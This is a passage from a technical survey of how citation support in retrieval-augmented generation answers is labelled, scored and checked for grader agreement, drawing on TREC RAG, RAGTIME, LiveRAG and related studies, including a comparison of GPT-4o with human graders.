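Partial support covers so much that researchers treat it in opposite ways. The *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* counts it as a failure because nobody knows which information in the sentence lacks support. *InsightRAG* counts it as a success when reporting a single rate of supported claims. Comparing the statement with the sentences that graders copied out in the audit would often show which part of the statement lacks support.

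### Other sets of labels

The simplest alternative is a yes-or-no label. Graders then have only one boundary to disagree about, but "late 1904" gets the same mark as an irrelevant page. This matters less for short claims, which have fewer parts that can fail separately. *VetScore* breaks answers into claims before applying yes-or-no labels. In a separate task, people score the potential for harm, so a dangerous error can count for more than a trivial one. The three support labels do not make that distinction.

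Yue and colleagues sort citations by the type of error instead of the degree of support. A citation is "attributable" if the source fully supports the answer, "extrapolatory" if the source lacks enough information to decide, and "contradictory" if the answer conflicts with it. They argue that this helps users understand what went wrong and developers fix it. A system that often contradicts its sources may be misreading them, while one with many extrapolatory answers may need to find better pages or stick more closely to the ones it has.

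This loses information about how close the source came to supporting the claim. One of their answers, on whether ketchup was once a medicine, claims that people in the early 1800s thought it could treat indigestion, jaundice and diarrhoea. The source describes a doctor who made these same claims about a tomato blend and published ketchup recipes in pill form, but the extract gives no date, and the label is extrapolatory. Another answer, also labelled extrapolatory, names Paul as the apostle with a thorn in his side and cites a page about thorn, a letter of the Old English alphabet.

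Yue and colleagues acknowledge that their categories can overlap in complicated cases, but call such cases very rare. That may be true of their data, because they graded only the first sentence that answered the question, and graded parts of it separately when each had its own citation. Longer sentences, like the list of basketball players, are more likely to be supported in one part and contradicted in another.

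*Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?* (2024) uses four labels: supportive, insufficient, contradictory and irrelevant. These labels would separate the page about the letter thorn from the one about ketchup. But graders would also have to distinguish insufficient from irrelevant, where they already have trouble with passages on the same topic.

*DeepFact* (2026), which checks long research reports written by AI, has an explicit rule for mixed sentences. A sentence is "contradictory" if any of its claims is contradicted, and "inconclusive" if none is contradicted but at least one is unresolved. With this rule, graders always know how to grade a list that is partly wrong, but one wrong detail outweighs any number of correct ones. *DeepFact* also checks whether an equally credible source disagrees, which a citation grader cannot judge from the cited page alone.

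The table applies five sets of definitions to four of the examples above, treating the cited source as the only evidence.

| Label set | "Late 1904" | Six basketball players | German unemployment rate | Page about the letter thorn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rashkin and colleagues | No | No | No | No |
| Liu and colleagues (paper) | Partial | Partial | No support | No support |
| Yue and colleagues | Extrapolatory | Contradictory | Contradictory | Extrapolatory |
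| *DeepFact* | Inconclusive | Contradictory | Contradictory | Inconclusive |
| *Peerify* | Partially supported | Partially supported | Not supported | Not determined |

None of the five gives all four examples different labels. Graders could distinguish them by answering two questions: how much of the statement the passage supports, and whether the passage contradicts any of it. "Late 1904" would then be partial without contradiction, the basketball list partial with contradiction, the unemployment rate unsupported with contradiction, and the page about the letter thorn unsupported without contradiction. Graders would have to make a second judgement for every pair, though those in the audit already had a button for pages that refute a statement.

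*Peerify* and *SemanticCite* also allow for uncertainty. *SemanticCite* sends ambiguous citations for a closer look at the evidence. In *Peerify*, "not determined" covers claims that are too vague to check, that depend on work outside the paper, or that the paper does not address. Such a label saves graders from guessing, but it also lets them avoid deciding hard cases.

The label for uncertainty also changes what "not supported" means. *Peerify* uses "not supported" only for claims that the paper contradicts or whose content is demonstrably absent. Its example is a reviewer's complaint that there is no ablation study (an experiment that removes parts of a system to see what they contribute) when the paper has a whole section on one. In citation grading, a page that doesn't address a claim gives it no support, because the system offered that page as evidence. The rate of "not supported" claims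 in *Peerify* therefore isn't comparable with the rate of "no support" in the audit.

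## Turning labels into scores

To compare systems, researchers turn thousands of support labels into a few numbers. They have to decide how much credit to give for partial support, and how to treat sentences that cite several pages or none. These choices differed between the 2023 audit and the two TREC tracks, and they can produce very different scores from the same labels.

### The audit's recall and precision

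Liu and colleagues compute two scores. The first is citation recall, the share of statements needing a citation that their citations fully support:

citation recall = fully supported statements / statements that need a citation

The second is citation precision, the share of citations that support their statement:

citation precision = (T_fs + T_ps) / N

N is the number of citations in the answer, and T_fs is the number that fully support their statements. T_ps is the number of citations that partially support a statement when its citations fully support it together but none does so alone.

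The sentence about the health benefits of cycling shows why the formula includes T_ps. It cites two pages, one on cardiovascular health and one on cholesterol. Each gives partial support, but together they give full support, so both count and the sentence's precision is 2/2. The CNN page in the answer about the Webb telescope also gives partial support, but the sentence that cites it lacks full joint support, so the page doesn't count. Only one of that answer's three citations counts, so its precision is 1/3.

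The condition that no citation gives full support alone is meant to stop systems from getting credit for redundant citations, but it can give odd results. If the cycling sentence gains a third citation, to a page that covers both benefits, the two partial citations stop counting and precision falls from 2/2 to 1/3, although the reader can now check the whole sentence on one page. If the third page covers only cholesterol, all three citations count and precision is 3/3, even though one of them is unnecessary.

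Graders need to label partial support and judge whether the citations together support the claim to apply this formula. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (2023) describes ALCE, an early automatic benchmark. ALCE uses a model that cannot detect partial support, so its precision scores are lower than those from human graders.

Liu and colleagues combine recall and precision into citation F1, their harmonic mean:

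citation F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, stays close to the lower of the two scores. If a system cites a source for only one sentence in ten, and that source fully supports the sentence, its precision is 100% and its recall is 10%. The ordinary average would be 55%, but F1 is 18%.

### TREC's half credit

TREC's RAG track assigns a weight of 1 to full support, 0.5 to partial support and 0 to no support. Thakur and colleagues add up the weights and divide by the number of citations to get weighted precision, or by the number of sentences to get weighted recall. The 2025 track kept the same weights and formulas.

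Thakur and colleagues illustrate this with a three-sentence answer. The first sentence has a citation that partially supports it, the second has one that fully supports it, and the third has no citation. The weights add up to 1.5, so weighted precision is 1.5/2, or 0.75, and weighted recall is 1.5/3, or 0.5.

Because TREC's graders check only the first citation in each sentence, precision and recall contain almost the same information. They have the same numerator, so an answer's recall is its precision multiplied by the share of its sentences that have a citation. One submission in 2024 scored 0.698 for precision and 0.445 for recall, so roughly a third of its sentences must have had no citation.

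The sample answer about sport in the *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* has 13 sentences, and four of them have no citation. Even if every citation fully supported its sentence, the answer's weighted recall could not exceed 9/13, or about 0.69.

Bad citations after the first do not lower a system's precision, because graders do not check every citation. Precision therefore does not penalise overcitation, contrary to what Thakur and colleagues say.

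### RAGTIME's strict rule

The RAGTIME track scores sentences instead of citations. A sentence counts as supported only if every document it cites fully supports it on its own. The score, sentence support, is the share of sentences that pass. The cycling sentence fails this test, although it gets full credit in the audit and would get half credit at TREC's RAG track.

The *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* gives the organisers' reason, which is that when a document partially supports a sentence, nobody knows which information it leaves unsupported. This fairly describes their data, because their graders judged each pair of sentence and document separately. Two partial labels could mean that the documents support different parts of the sentence or the same part. The audit avoided this problem by asking whether the cited documents together supported the sentence, which takes one more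 judgement for each sentence with several citations.

The organisers' reason doesn't explain why a sentence should fail when one of its documents fully supports it and another is irrelevant. A reader could check that sentence by opening the supporting document. The strict rule makes more sense as a way to discourage bad citations, but then a low score could mean that many claims lack support or that the system cites too much.

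The names of the scores can also mislead. RAGTIME's organisers describe sentence support as "precision-based", but Liu and colleagues call the share of supported sentences recall. RAGTIME's F1 also differs, because it combines sentence support with nugget coverage, the share of the facts expected in a good report that the generated report states and properly cites.

### One answer under all three sets of rules

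Consider an answer with five sentences and six citations, labelled *a* to *f*. The table shows the credit that each sentence earns.

| Sentence | Its citations | Audit (recall) | TREC RAG (first citation only) | RAGTIME |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | *a* full | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | *b* partial, *c* partial, jointly full | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | *d* partial | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | *e* full, *f* none | 1 | 1 | 0 |
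| 5 | no citation | 0 | 0 | 0 or left out |
| Score | | 3/5 | 3/5 | 1/5 or 1/4 |

The audit's recall and TREC's weighted recall are both 3/5, but only by coincidence. The audit gives sentence 2 full credit and sentence 3 none, while TREC gives each of them half. Citing a page that fully supports sentence 3 would raise the audit's score to 4/5 and TREC's to 3.5/5.

The precision scores differ more. Under the audit's rules, *a*, *b*, *c* and *e* count, so precision is 4/6, or 67%, and F1 is 63%. TREC's weights would give 3.5/6, or 58%, if graders checked all six citations. If they checked only the first citation in each sentence, *c* and *f* would drop out and weighted precision would be 3/4, or 75%. If the system had also listed *f* before *e*, weighted precision would be 2/4, or 50%.

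RAGTIME's rule accepts only sentence 1, but the percentage depends on whether sentence 5 counts. The overview defines sentence support as a proportion of the report's sentences and makes no exception for uncited ones, which gives 1/5. *On the Evaluation of Machine-Generated Reports*, which sets out the framework RAGTIME follows, leaves out uncited sentences that need no citation and penalises those that do need one. *Auto-ARGUE* (Walden, Mason and colleagues, 2025) describes RAGTIME's automatic scoring software, which also penalises missing citations only where a sentence needs one. If sentence 5 is an introduction, that approach gives 1/4. The audit has a similar but much narrower exemption. If sentence 5 were a question to the user, the audit's recall would be 3/4.

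These exemptions can change a score a lot. *On the Evaluation of Machine-Generated Reports* scores a 16-sentence report on how *Avatar* and *Avengers: Endgame* each became the highest-grossing film. Its framework ignores the nine sentences without citations, five because they need none and four because it penalises a missing citation only the first time a claim occurs. It also ignores two properly cited sentences because their content wasn't among the facts the report had to cover. The remaining five sentences all pass, so the report's precision is 5/5. TREC's RAG track would count all 16 sentences, and because only seven have citations, the report's weighted recall could be at most 7/16, or 44%.

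Researchers also have to choose how to combine scores across answers. Suppose one answer has a single citation, which counts as good, and another has nine, of which three do. Averaging the two answers' precision gives 67%, but pooling their citations gives 4/10, or 40%. RAGTIME averages over topics, so a short report matters as much as a long one. Pooling makes more sense for estimating how often a citation is good, because it weights every citation equally.

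### What half a point assumes

With a weight of 0.5 for partial support, two partially supporting citations count the same as one with full support and one with none. Suppose two answers each have ten sentences, with one citation per sentence. In the first, every citation gives partial support. In the second, five give full support and five give none. Both answers score 0.5 at TREC, but in the audit the first scores 0 and the second scores 50%.

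A reader who wants sentences that can be checked in full should prefer the second answer, which has five. But if the first answer's faults are all as small as writing "late 1904" where the source gives "1904", the first answer is clearly better, since half the sentences in the second have no support at all. No fixed weight for partial support could be right in both cases, because the label covers such different faults.

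There is still a good argument for half credit. If partially supported sentences have half their claims backed on average, the weighted score equals the average share of supported claims. In the earlier calculation, where a passage backs each claim with probability 0.8, the share of sentences with full support falls from 80% to 51% as sentences grow from one claim to three, but the weighted score falls only from 0.80 to 0.75. The weighted score therefore depends much less on how the writer divides claims into sentences.

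The Wikipedia data from Kamoi and colleagues show the same thing without assuming independence. The rate of full support was 23 percentage points lower for whole sentences than for subclaims, but with half credit for partial support, the scores would be 60% for sentences and 65% for subclaims. Half credit therefore seems reasonable for comparing systems that write sentences of different lengths, though the resulting score is a poor estimate of how many sentences a reader can fully check.

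The choice of weight can also change which system scores higher. Suppose system A gets full support for 60% of its citations and no support for the rest, while system B gets full support for 40%, partial support for 50% and no support for 10%. With a weight of *w* for partial support, A scores 0.6 and B scores 0.4 + 0.5*w*, so B scores higher if *w* is above 0.4. At TREC's weight of 0.5, B leads by 0.65 to 0.6. If a small change in an arbitrary weight reverses the ranking, it is more accurate to say that the systems fail in different ways than to call one better.

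### Scores below zero

The 2025 LiveRAG challenge, a contest in which teams had two hours to answer 500 questions, used a scale from −1 to 1. *RMIT-ADM+S at the SIGIR 2025 LiveRAG Challenge* (Ran, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes the winning entry. In the team's own tests, a model gave each whole answer 1 for full support, 0 for partial support and −1 for no support. It compared answers with all the passages the system had retrieved, so it did not test individual citations. The organisers' leaderboard in the *SIGIR 2025 – LiveRAG Challenge Report* (2025) has the same range, and *RAGtifier* (2025), a paper on another entry, treats the three values as points on a continuous scale.

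The scale with negative scores ranks systems in the same order as TREC's when the labels are the same, even though it looks harsher. Each score on it is twice the TREC score minus 1, so a TREC score of 0.75 becomes 0.5.

The scales differ once systems can decline to answer. In LiveRAG, "I don't know" scored 0, the same as partial support. *TopClustRAG at SIGIR 2025 LiveRAG Challenge* (2025) reports that its system gave this reply to 109 of the 500 questions and still came second in its session for faithfulness, the challenge's name for support. It averaged 0.46 over all questions, which works out at 0.59 over those it answered. Declining lowered its average, but an unsupported answer would have lowered it more. This is a sensible incentive if a wrong answer is worse than none, but a system that never answered would score higher than one with more unsupported answers than fully supported ones.

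Grading a whole answer also makes the middle score, 0, very broad. A ten-sentence answer gets 0 whether one of its sentences is unsupported or nine are.

### Satisfying the rules cheaply

A system can raise its precision by citing less. Removing *d* and *f* from the five-sentence answer raises the audit's precision from 4/6 to 4/4 and leaves recall at 3/5. Removing *f* helps the reader, but removing *d* takes away the only page that supports any part of sentence 3. Under TREC's scoring, removing *d* raises weighted precision from 3/4 to 2.5/3 but lowers weighted recall from 3/5 to 2.5/5, so half credit gives developers some reason to keep it.

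Deleting whole sentences works even better. Without sentences 3 and 5, the audit's recall rises to 3/3. Readers benefit if the deleted sentences were unreliable but lose out if they were true, useful and merely hard to source. The approach also depends on how well the system can tell which sentences have support. One RAGTIME system, described in NIST's *TREC 2025 Proceedings*, kept only sentences whose citations passed an automatic support check. Nine of its team's runs have sentence support scores from both RAGTIME's automatic grader and labels that came mostly from people. Those runs scored between 0.83 and 0.96 with the automatic grader, but only between 0.49 and 0.64 with the mostly human labels.

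Citing more pages can raise the audit's recall, since each extra page might supply a missing detail. Liu and colleagues point out that a system could get high recall by citing every page on the internet after each statement, but its precision would be terrible, so they report both scores.

RAGTIME's rule has the opposite effect, because each extra citation gives a sentence another chance to fail. If each document fully supports a sentence with probability 0.8, independently of the others, a sentence with one citation passes 80% of the time and one with three passes 51%. Citing one document per sentence is safest, and in the short multilingual reports four of the nine teams averaged almost exactly that. Another team averaged more than three, and its runs had the three lowest scores for sentence support. The strict rule probably contributed, but it can't be the whole explanation, because those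 runs also did badly on the facts they covered.

At the other extreme, one team submitted each English report as a single "sentence" of more than 10,000 characters, with 50 citations to an average of about 38 different articles. Under the strict rule, such a sentence could pass only if every cited article supported all of it.

Copying scores well under every rule, because a page will nearly always fully support a sentence taken from it word for word. In the audit, systems whose sentences were closer to their sources also had higher precision, with a correlation of 0.80 across only four systems. Liu and colleagues give an example in which Bing Chat was asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society. It copied statements about biological evolution from the pages it cited, so the citations supported them, but the statements didn't answer the question.

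Copied text can still be useful to readers. RAGTIME's organisers entered a simple system that extracts text from documents, and it had the highest F1 of all runs on the mostly human labels. Unlike in the Bing Chat example, the extracts contained facts the report needed. The system cited about 1.7 documents per sentence, so a system can do well under the strict rule while citing more than one.

A content score helps distinguish useful copying from useless copying. One RAGTIME run got 0.971 for sentence support from the automatic grader but covered less than 1% of the expected facts, and its F1 was 0.017. Both parts of the audit's F1 measure citations, so an answer made entirely of irrelevant quotations with correct links could score 100%.

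### Publishing the label counts

Researchers should publish the number of full, partial and no-support labels beside any score, along with the number of uncited sentences. Other researchers could then apply a different weight to partial support, or see when two systems with the same score fail in different ways. Thakur and colleagues report label counts for all the 2024 submissions combined, but for individual submissions they list only the two scores and the average number of sentences.

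Some scoring rules require more than the total number of each label. The five-sentence answer has two full labels, three partial labels and one label of no support. Given only these totals, its precision under the audit's rules could be from 2/6 to 5/6, depending on which citations share a sentence and whether they jointly support it. Researchers should therefore also release each sentence's labels, in citation order, and the judgements of joint support.

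## Testing whether human graders agree

A system's citation score can change with the grader, even if its answers stay the same, because people may label the same citation differently. Researchers check for this by having several people grade the same pairs of statement and cited passage and counting how often their labels match.

### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, asked language models clinical questions and told them to back each claim with a word-for-word quote from a medical guideline. Two people graded 70 pairs of claim and quote. The table shows how many pairs got each combination of labels, with contradictions counted as no support.

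| | Grader 2: full | Grader 2: partial | Grader 2: none | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grader 1: full | 33 | 1 | 0 | 34 |
| Grader 1: partial | 2 | 25 | 1 | 28 |
| Grader 1: none | 1 | 1 | 6 | 8 |
| Total | 36 | 27 | 7 | 70 |

The graders chose the same label for 33 + 25 + 6 = 64 pairs, so their raw agreement is 64/70, or 91.4%.

Some of those matches would happen by luck. If the graders had handed out the same numbers of labels at random, both would have chosen full support for 34/70 × 36/70 of the pairs, which is 25%. Adding the same calculation for the other two labels gives a chance agreement of about 41.6%. Cohen's kappa measures how far the graders got from chance towards perfect agreement:

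kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.914 − 0.416) / (1 − 0.416) = 0.85

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

Kappa can be low even when graders nearly always agree, if one label dominates. In *SimInter* (Shahabi, Roshandel and colleagues, 2026), three graduate students checked claims about film viewers' tastes against transcripts of simulated interviews. With full and partial support merged into one label, two of the students agreed on 93.3% of claims, but their kappa was only 0.20. Both marked almost every claim as supported, so they would have agreed on about 92% by chance.

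Ordinary kappa also counts a split between full and partial support the same as a split between full and none. Weighted kappa penalises bigger gaps more. In the common quadratic version, a one-step gap counts 1 and a two-step gap counts 4. The clinical graders had five one-step disagreements and one two-step disagreement, for a total of 9, where chance would give about 63.5. Weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 9/63.5, or 0.86, almost the same as before.

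Weighting kappa by the size of each disagreement makes more difference in the study by Shahabi and colleagues. The students used four labels, including one for contradictions. Across the three pairs of students, ordinary kappa ranged from 0.19 to 0.43 and weighted kappa from 0.40 to 0.52. Nearly all the disagreements were one step apart, and about three-quarters were between full and partial support.

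The right weights depend on the score researchers plan to compute. TREC gives half credit for partial support, so confusing full with partial support changes the score half as much as confusing full with none, and a two-step disagreement should count twice as much as a one-step disagreement. In the audit's recall, a sentence with one citation counts only if that citation fully supports it. Confusing full with partial support then changes recall as much as confusing full with none, so weighted kappa would overstate the labels' reliability for measuring recall.

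### The 2023 audit's check

Liu and colleagues had three people grade each of 250 randomly chosen answers and one person grade each of the rest. Pairs of graders agreed 94.6% of the time on whether a statement needed a citation, 82.0% on whether a citation supported its statement, and 82.2% on whether a statement's citations together supported it. Liu and colleagues call these rates high but don't report kappa.

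It is unclear whether the 82.0% agreement was calculated using all three support labels or after merging them into two. The released annotations appear to contain just one grading per answer, so outsiders can't recompute it. However, Liu and colleagues also report an F1 score of 91.0 for how well individual labels match the majority label, which hints that they used two labels. With three graders and two labels, either everyone agrees or one person dissents, so the match with the majority is always exactly halfway between pairwise agreement and 100%, as 91.0 is between 82.0 and 100.

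With three labels, three graders can each choose a different one, which would usually lower the second figure slightly. The audit's fluency ratings, which had three options, show a small shortfall of this kind. The support grades do not, so either Liu and colleagues merged two support labels for this check, or their graders almost never split three ways. Either way, 82.0% agreement means that all three graders gave the same label to about 73% of citations, and one dissented on the other 27%.

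### What 82% agreement can hide

Even if the 82% agreement does cover three labels, it is weak evidence that graders agree on partial support. Zhang, Aliannejadi and colleagues count 12,681 graded pairs from the audit, of which 6,616 have full support, 1,445 partial and 4,620 none. Only 11.4% of the pairs have partial support, so graders could disagree about most of those and still agree often overall.

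Suppose that two graders each give partial support to 11.4% of pairs, and that they disagree on 18% of all pairs. Let *x* be the percentage that both call partial. Each grader then has another 11.4 − *x* that the other labels differently, and these can't add up to more than the total disagreement:

2 × (11.4 − *x*) ≤ 18, so *x* ≥ 2.4

Under those assumptions, the graders could therefore agree on as few as 2.4 of the 11.4 points, or about one partial label in five. They would reach this lower bound only if every disagreement involved partial support. If every disagreement were between full and no support, they would agree on every partial label.

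The bound also depends on label counts that are in doubt. Another set of labels released from the audit has 11,037 pairs, with 72.9% full support, 17.2% partial and 9.9% none. This fits the audit's headline finding that 74.5% of citations support their statements. The counts from Zhang, Aliannejadi and colleagues don't fit it, because full and partial support together make up only 63.6% of their pairs. Zhang and colleagues cut the cited pages into short chunks and searched these for the evidence that graders had copied. Some supported pairs may have lost their label when the search failed, but this is a guess.

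With partial support at 17.2%, the same calculation gives a minimum overlap of 8.2 points, nearly half the partial labels. If the 82% agreement covers three labels, kappa would also change, from about 0.69 with the first set of label shares to 0.58 with the second.

Researchers could avoid this guesswork by reporting agreement for each label. The usual measure is twice the number of pairs that both graders gave the label, divided by the total number of times the two graders used it. For the clinical claims, this is 94% for full support, 91% for partial support and 80% for no support.

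Graders' agreement on which citations are unsupported can be very different from their overall agreement. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) compares automatic graders on 300 citations. One pair agreed 92% of the time, but their agreement on which citations to flag as unsupported was only 30%. The second figure would matter more to a developer who wanted to find bad citations.

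### Comparing agreement across studies

Rashkin and colleagues had five people apply the yes-or-no "according to" test to each item. Pairs of graders agreed 88% to 92% of the time, depending on the kind of text. Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but can handle more than two graders, was between 0.69 and 0.79. Kamoi and colleagues report an alpha of 0.62 for the three labels in WiCE. In *Peerify*, two people used four labels on 300 claims from peer reviews and reached a kappa of about 0.96.

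| Study | Text that graders checked against | Choice of items | Labels | Raw agreement | Kappa or alpha |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liu and colleagues | Whole web pages | Random answers | Two or three | 82% | Not reported |
| Rashkin and colleagues, replies to questions | A retrieved passage | Random replies from short conversations | Two | 89% | 0.76 |
| Rashkin and colleagues, news summaries | A news article | Random summaries | Two | 89% | 0.69 |
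| Kamoi and colleagues | Web articles, about 120 sentences | Easy claims removed | Three | Not reported | 0.62 |
| *Verifiable by Construction* | Short quotes | Balanced using an automatic grader's labels | Three | 91% | 0.85 |
| Shahabi and colleagues | A ten-turn interview | Random claims | Four | 46–70% | 0.19–0.43 |
| *Peerify* | Probably discussions between authors and reviewers | Claims from peer reviews | Four | Not reported | 0.96 |

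When the audit's graders judged joint support, they used the same yes-or-no test as Rashkin and colleagues but agreed only 82.2% of the time. The number of labels therefore can't explain the gap in agreement between the two studies, and this result counts against the idea that yes-or-no labels are more reliable than three levels.

Differences in training and in how much graders had to read are more likely explanations. Rashkin and colleagues employed nine full-time graders, trained them in stages and gave them the source text. Liu and colleagues' crowd workers had to search whole web pages, sometimes several for one statement. Even among Rashkin and colleagues' graders, alpha was lower for news summaries than for replies to questions. By the end of the study, graders still took 264 seconds to check each summary, compared with 73 for each conversational reply.

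Agreement also depends on which items are graded. Kamoi and colleagues removed claims that a model could easily verify, leaving harder ones that people are more likely to disagree about. The clinical sample had 30 pairs that an automatic grader had labelled full support, 30 partial and 10 neither. Chance agreement is lower in a balanced mix like this than in a sample dominated by full support, so the same raw agreement gives a higher kappa.

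*Peerify* shows that people can apply partial support consistently. The label makes up 107 of its 300 final labels. If both graders used the labels at roughly their final rates, a kappa of 0.96 implies only about nine disagreements, so they must have agreed on nearly all the partial labels. The graders had formal training in computer science and detailed guidelines with examples. But they seem to have judged each claim from the authors' replies to the reviewer, and a reply such as "yes, but only on two datasets" makes partial support much easier to recognize.

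Small samples make all these comparisons imprecise. In *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026), two people graded 250 scientific claims against candidate evidence and reached a kappa of 0.73, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.59 to 0.85. When they agreed that the evidence was insufficient, they chose the same reason only 54.9% of the time. Splitting "no support" into finer categories would give developers more information, but graders might not apply those categories consistently.

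### Careless grading or an ambiguous sentence

Graders may disagree because one of them made a mistake, or because the sentence reasonably allows two labels. Raw agreement can't distinguish these cases. Suppose there are two labels and every sentence has a right answer, but each grader independently gets it wrong 10% of the time. Two graders agree when both are right (81%) or both are wrong (1%), so they agree on 82% of sentences. Now suppose graders never make mistakes, but 36% of sentences are so ambiguous that each grader picks a label at random. They agree on the other 64% of sentences and on half of the ambiguous ones, which is also 82% in total.

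A third grader doesn't help, because all three would agree on 73% of sentences in either case. With five graders, the patterns differ:

| How five graders split | Mistakes 10% of the time | 36% of sentences ambiguous |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5–0 | 59% | 66% |
| 4–1 | 33% | 11% |
| 3–2 | 8% | 23% |

When five people grade each item, frequent 4–1 splits suggest that graders are making mistakes, while frequent 3–2 splits suggest that the items are ambiguous. Rashkin and colleagues, who had each item graded five times, recommend that other researchers separate unanimous cases from ambiguous ones, but for simplicity they use the majority label in their own results.

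Having the same person grade a pair again some weeks later shows whether they give it the same label. A grader who keeps the label probably has a reason for it, even if others disagree. One who changes it may have made a mistake the first time or may be unsure, so it helps to have written reasons too.

Rashkin and colleagues required graders to write reasons for their judgments during a pilot of 50 to 100 items for each task, and used the reasons to find common errors and revise the instructions. Writing reasons slowed the graders, who spent an average of 375 seconds on each conversational reply in the pilot and 137 seconds at the start of the main study, when they no longer had to write them.

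Comparing the sentences graders copied from a page as evidence is an easier way to see why their labels differ. If two graders copied the same sentence but chose different labels, they disagree about what it supports, but if they copied different sentences, one may have missed something.

Graders sometimes disagree because the instructions are ambiguous, even when the sentence is clear. One of Shahabi and colleagues' students graded 24.8% of claims as fully supported, while the other two gave that grade to 41.9% and 68.6%. The strictest student seems to have required nearly the same wording in the interview, while the others accepted paraphrases. Shahabi and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions didn't specify how much evidence full support required, so more careful reading would not have resolved the disagreement.

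Adjudication, in which people discuss a disputed label, can show whether a case has a right answer. Two researchers on Rashkin's team independently graded 50 conversational replies and 50 summaries, then discussed them. They could mark a case as "either option acceptable", which is better than forcing them to agree, since that would hide their doubt. Most of their disagreements with the ordinary graders came from vague sources or answers, and the researchers tended to be stricter.

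The ordinary graders agreed with each other on 89% of the replies but with the researchers on only 78%. Graders can be lenient in the same way, as these were when they accepted a source that mentioned only "mayer" for a claim about John Mayer, and measuring their agreement with each other won't detect this. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026) provides some more reassuring evidence. An expert found that labels were almost always correct when two graders agreed on them, though the samples had only 15 and 49 citations.

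### Reducing disagreement

Qualification tests remove people who misunderstand the task. Liu and colleagues asked candidates to read the guidelines and grade five answers, then gave each candidate personal feedback. Kamoi and colleagues used three examples, including hard ones, and admitted 23 workers. It is hard to know how much either test helped without a comparison group that skipped it.

The evidence that continued feedback helps is slightly better. A project lead checked samples of Rashkin and colleagues' summary grades and judged 67% correct in the first batch, then 87%, 94% and 100% in the next three. The first sample contained only about five judgements, so the 67% could easily be due to chance.

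The high agreement on short clinical quotes suggests that graders agree more often when they don't have to find the evidence, though the samples are too different to prove it. Researchers could test this by giving a second group of graders only the sentences that the first group copied. The second group would not see any evidence that the first group missed, so some graders would still need the whole page.

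Graders who choose "partial" should also mark which part of the claim is unsupported. Two people can both choose "partial" for the sentence about Macquarie Island, one because the page omits its location and the other because they overlooked the part about humidity. Their grades would still count as a match in agreement statistics. Kamoi and colleagues had workers mark the unsupported words in each subclaim, which would expose the difference. Unsupported words made up about a quarter of the text in partially supported subclaims.

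Using several graders per pair reduces mistakes. If each grader is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others, the majority of three is wrong 2.8% of the time and the majority of five is wrong 0.9% of the time. Kamoi and colleagues used five workers for each example in their development and test sets. When the researchers graded 50 test claims themselves, judging only whether each subclaim had full support, they matched the workers' combined labels 94.4% of the time.

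A majority vote doesn't resolve real ambiguity, because a new panel could easily vote the other way. For ambiguous sentences, publishing how the graders split is more informative.

Extra graders cost money, and a comparison of systems may not need them for every pair. If graders make random mistakes 10% of the time, a system whose true rate of full support is 70% will score about 66%, and one at 50% will still score 50%. The gap shrinks, but with enough citations the better system will still score higher. Differences in strictness are a bigger problem. Shahabi and colleagues' strictest and most lenient students differed by 44 percentage points on the same claims, more than most differences between search engines. Each grader should therefore grade a similar share of every system's answers, so that no system gets stricter graders than another.

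## Comparing human graders with GPT-4o at TREC 2024

Grading by hand is expensive, so Thakur and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o could replace NIST's graders in the 2024 RAG track. They took up to two submissions from each team, 45 in all, and used their answers to 36 queries. NIST's graders and GPT-4o labelled the same 10,907 pairs, each consisting of a sentence and a passage it cited.

For 22 of the queries, the graders saw only the sentence and the passage. For the other 14, they also saw GPT-4o's label and could keep or change it. GPT-4o received one sentence and passage at a time and had to reply with only a label.

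### The two sets of labels

| Queries | Labels from | Full | Partial | None |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 22, graded from scratch | NIST's graders | 2,752 | 1,652 | 2,338 |
| | GPT-4o | 3,110 | 2,421 | 1,211 |
| 14, graders saw GPT-4o's label | NIST's graders | 1,812 | 1,076 | 1,277 |
| | GPT-4o | 2,045 | 1,330 | 790 |

GPT-4o was more lenient than NIST's graders. On the 22 queries graded from scratch, the graders chose "no support" nearly twice as often as GPT-4o did. With half credit for partial support, the overall score is 0.53 using the graders' labels and 0.64 using GPT-4o's. The graders' narrower definition of "no support" can't explain the difference, since it should have made them choose that label less often.

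Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, a shorter conference version of the study, show how the labels line up. These are the percentages for the 6,742 pairs graded from scratch:

| | GPT-4o: full | GPT-4o: partial | GPT-4o: none |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NIST's grader: full | 30.4 | 8.9 | 1.5 |
| NIST's grader: partial | 9.8 | 11.9 | 2.8 |
| NIST's grader: none | 5.9 | 15.1 | 13.7 |

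The labels match for 30.4 + 11.9 + 13.7 = 56.0% of pairs. Thakur and colleagues don't report kappa for the full set of labels, but the published totals are enough to calculate it. Chance agreement is 0.408 × 0.461 for full support, plus 0.245 × 0.359 for partial and 0.347 × 0.180 for none, which comes to 0.339:

kappa = (0.560 − 0.339) / (1 − 0.339) = 0.33

With weights that match TREC's half credit, weighted kappa is 0.43.

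GPT-4o and the human graders agreed least on partial support. By the earlier measure of agreement for each label, they agreed 70% of the time on full support, 52% on no support and 39% on partial support. Chance alone would produce 29% agreement on partial support.

The 56% agreement between people and GPT-4o is hard to judge because the study doesn't report how often two of NIST's graders agreed with each other. Graders in the 2023 audit agreed on 82% of citations, but they may have used only two labels. Merging the partial and no support labels at TREC would raise the agreement between people and GPT-4o to 74%.

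### When graders saw GPT-4o's label

On the 14 queries where graders saw GPT-4o's label, they matched it 72% of the time, and the same calculation gives a kappa of 0.57. The higher agreement doesn't show that the graders did a better job.

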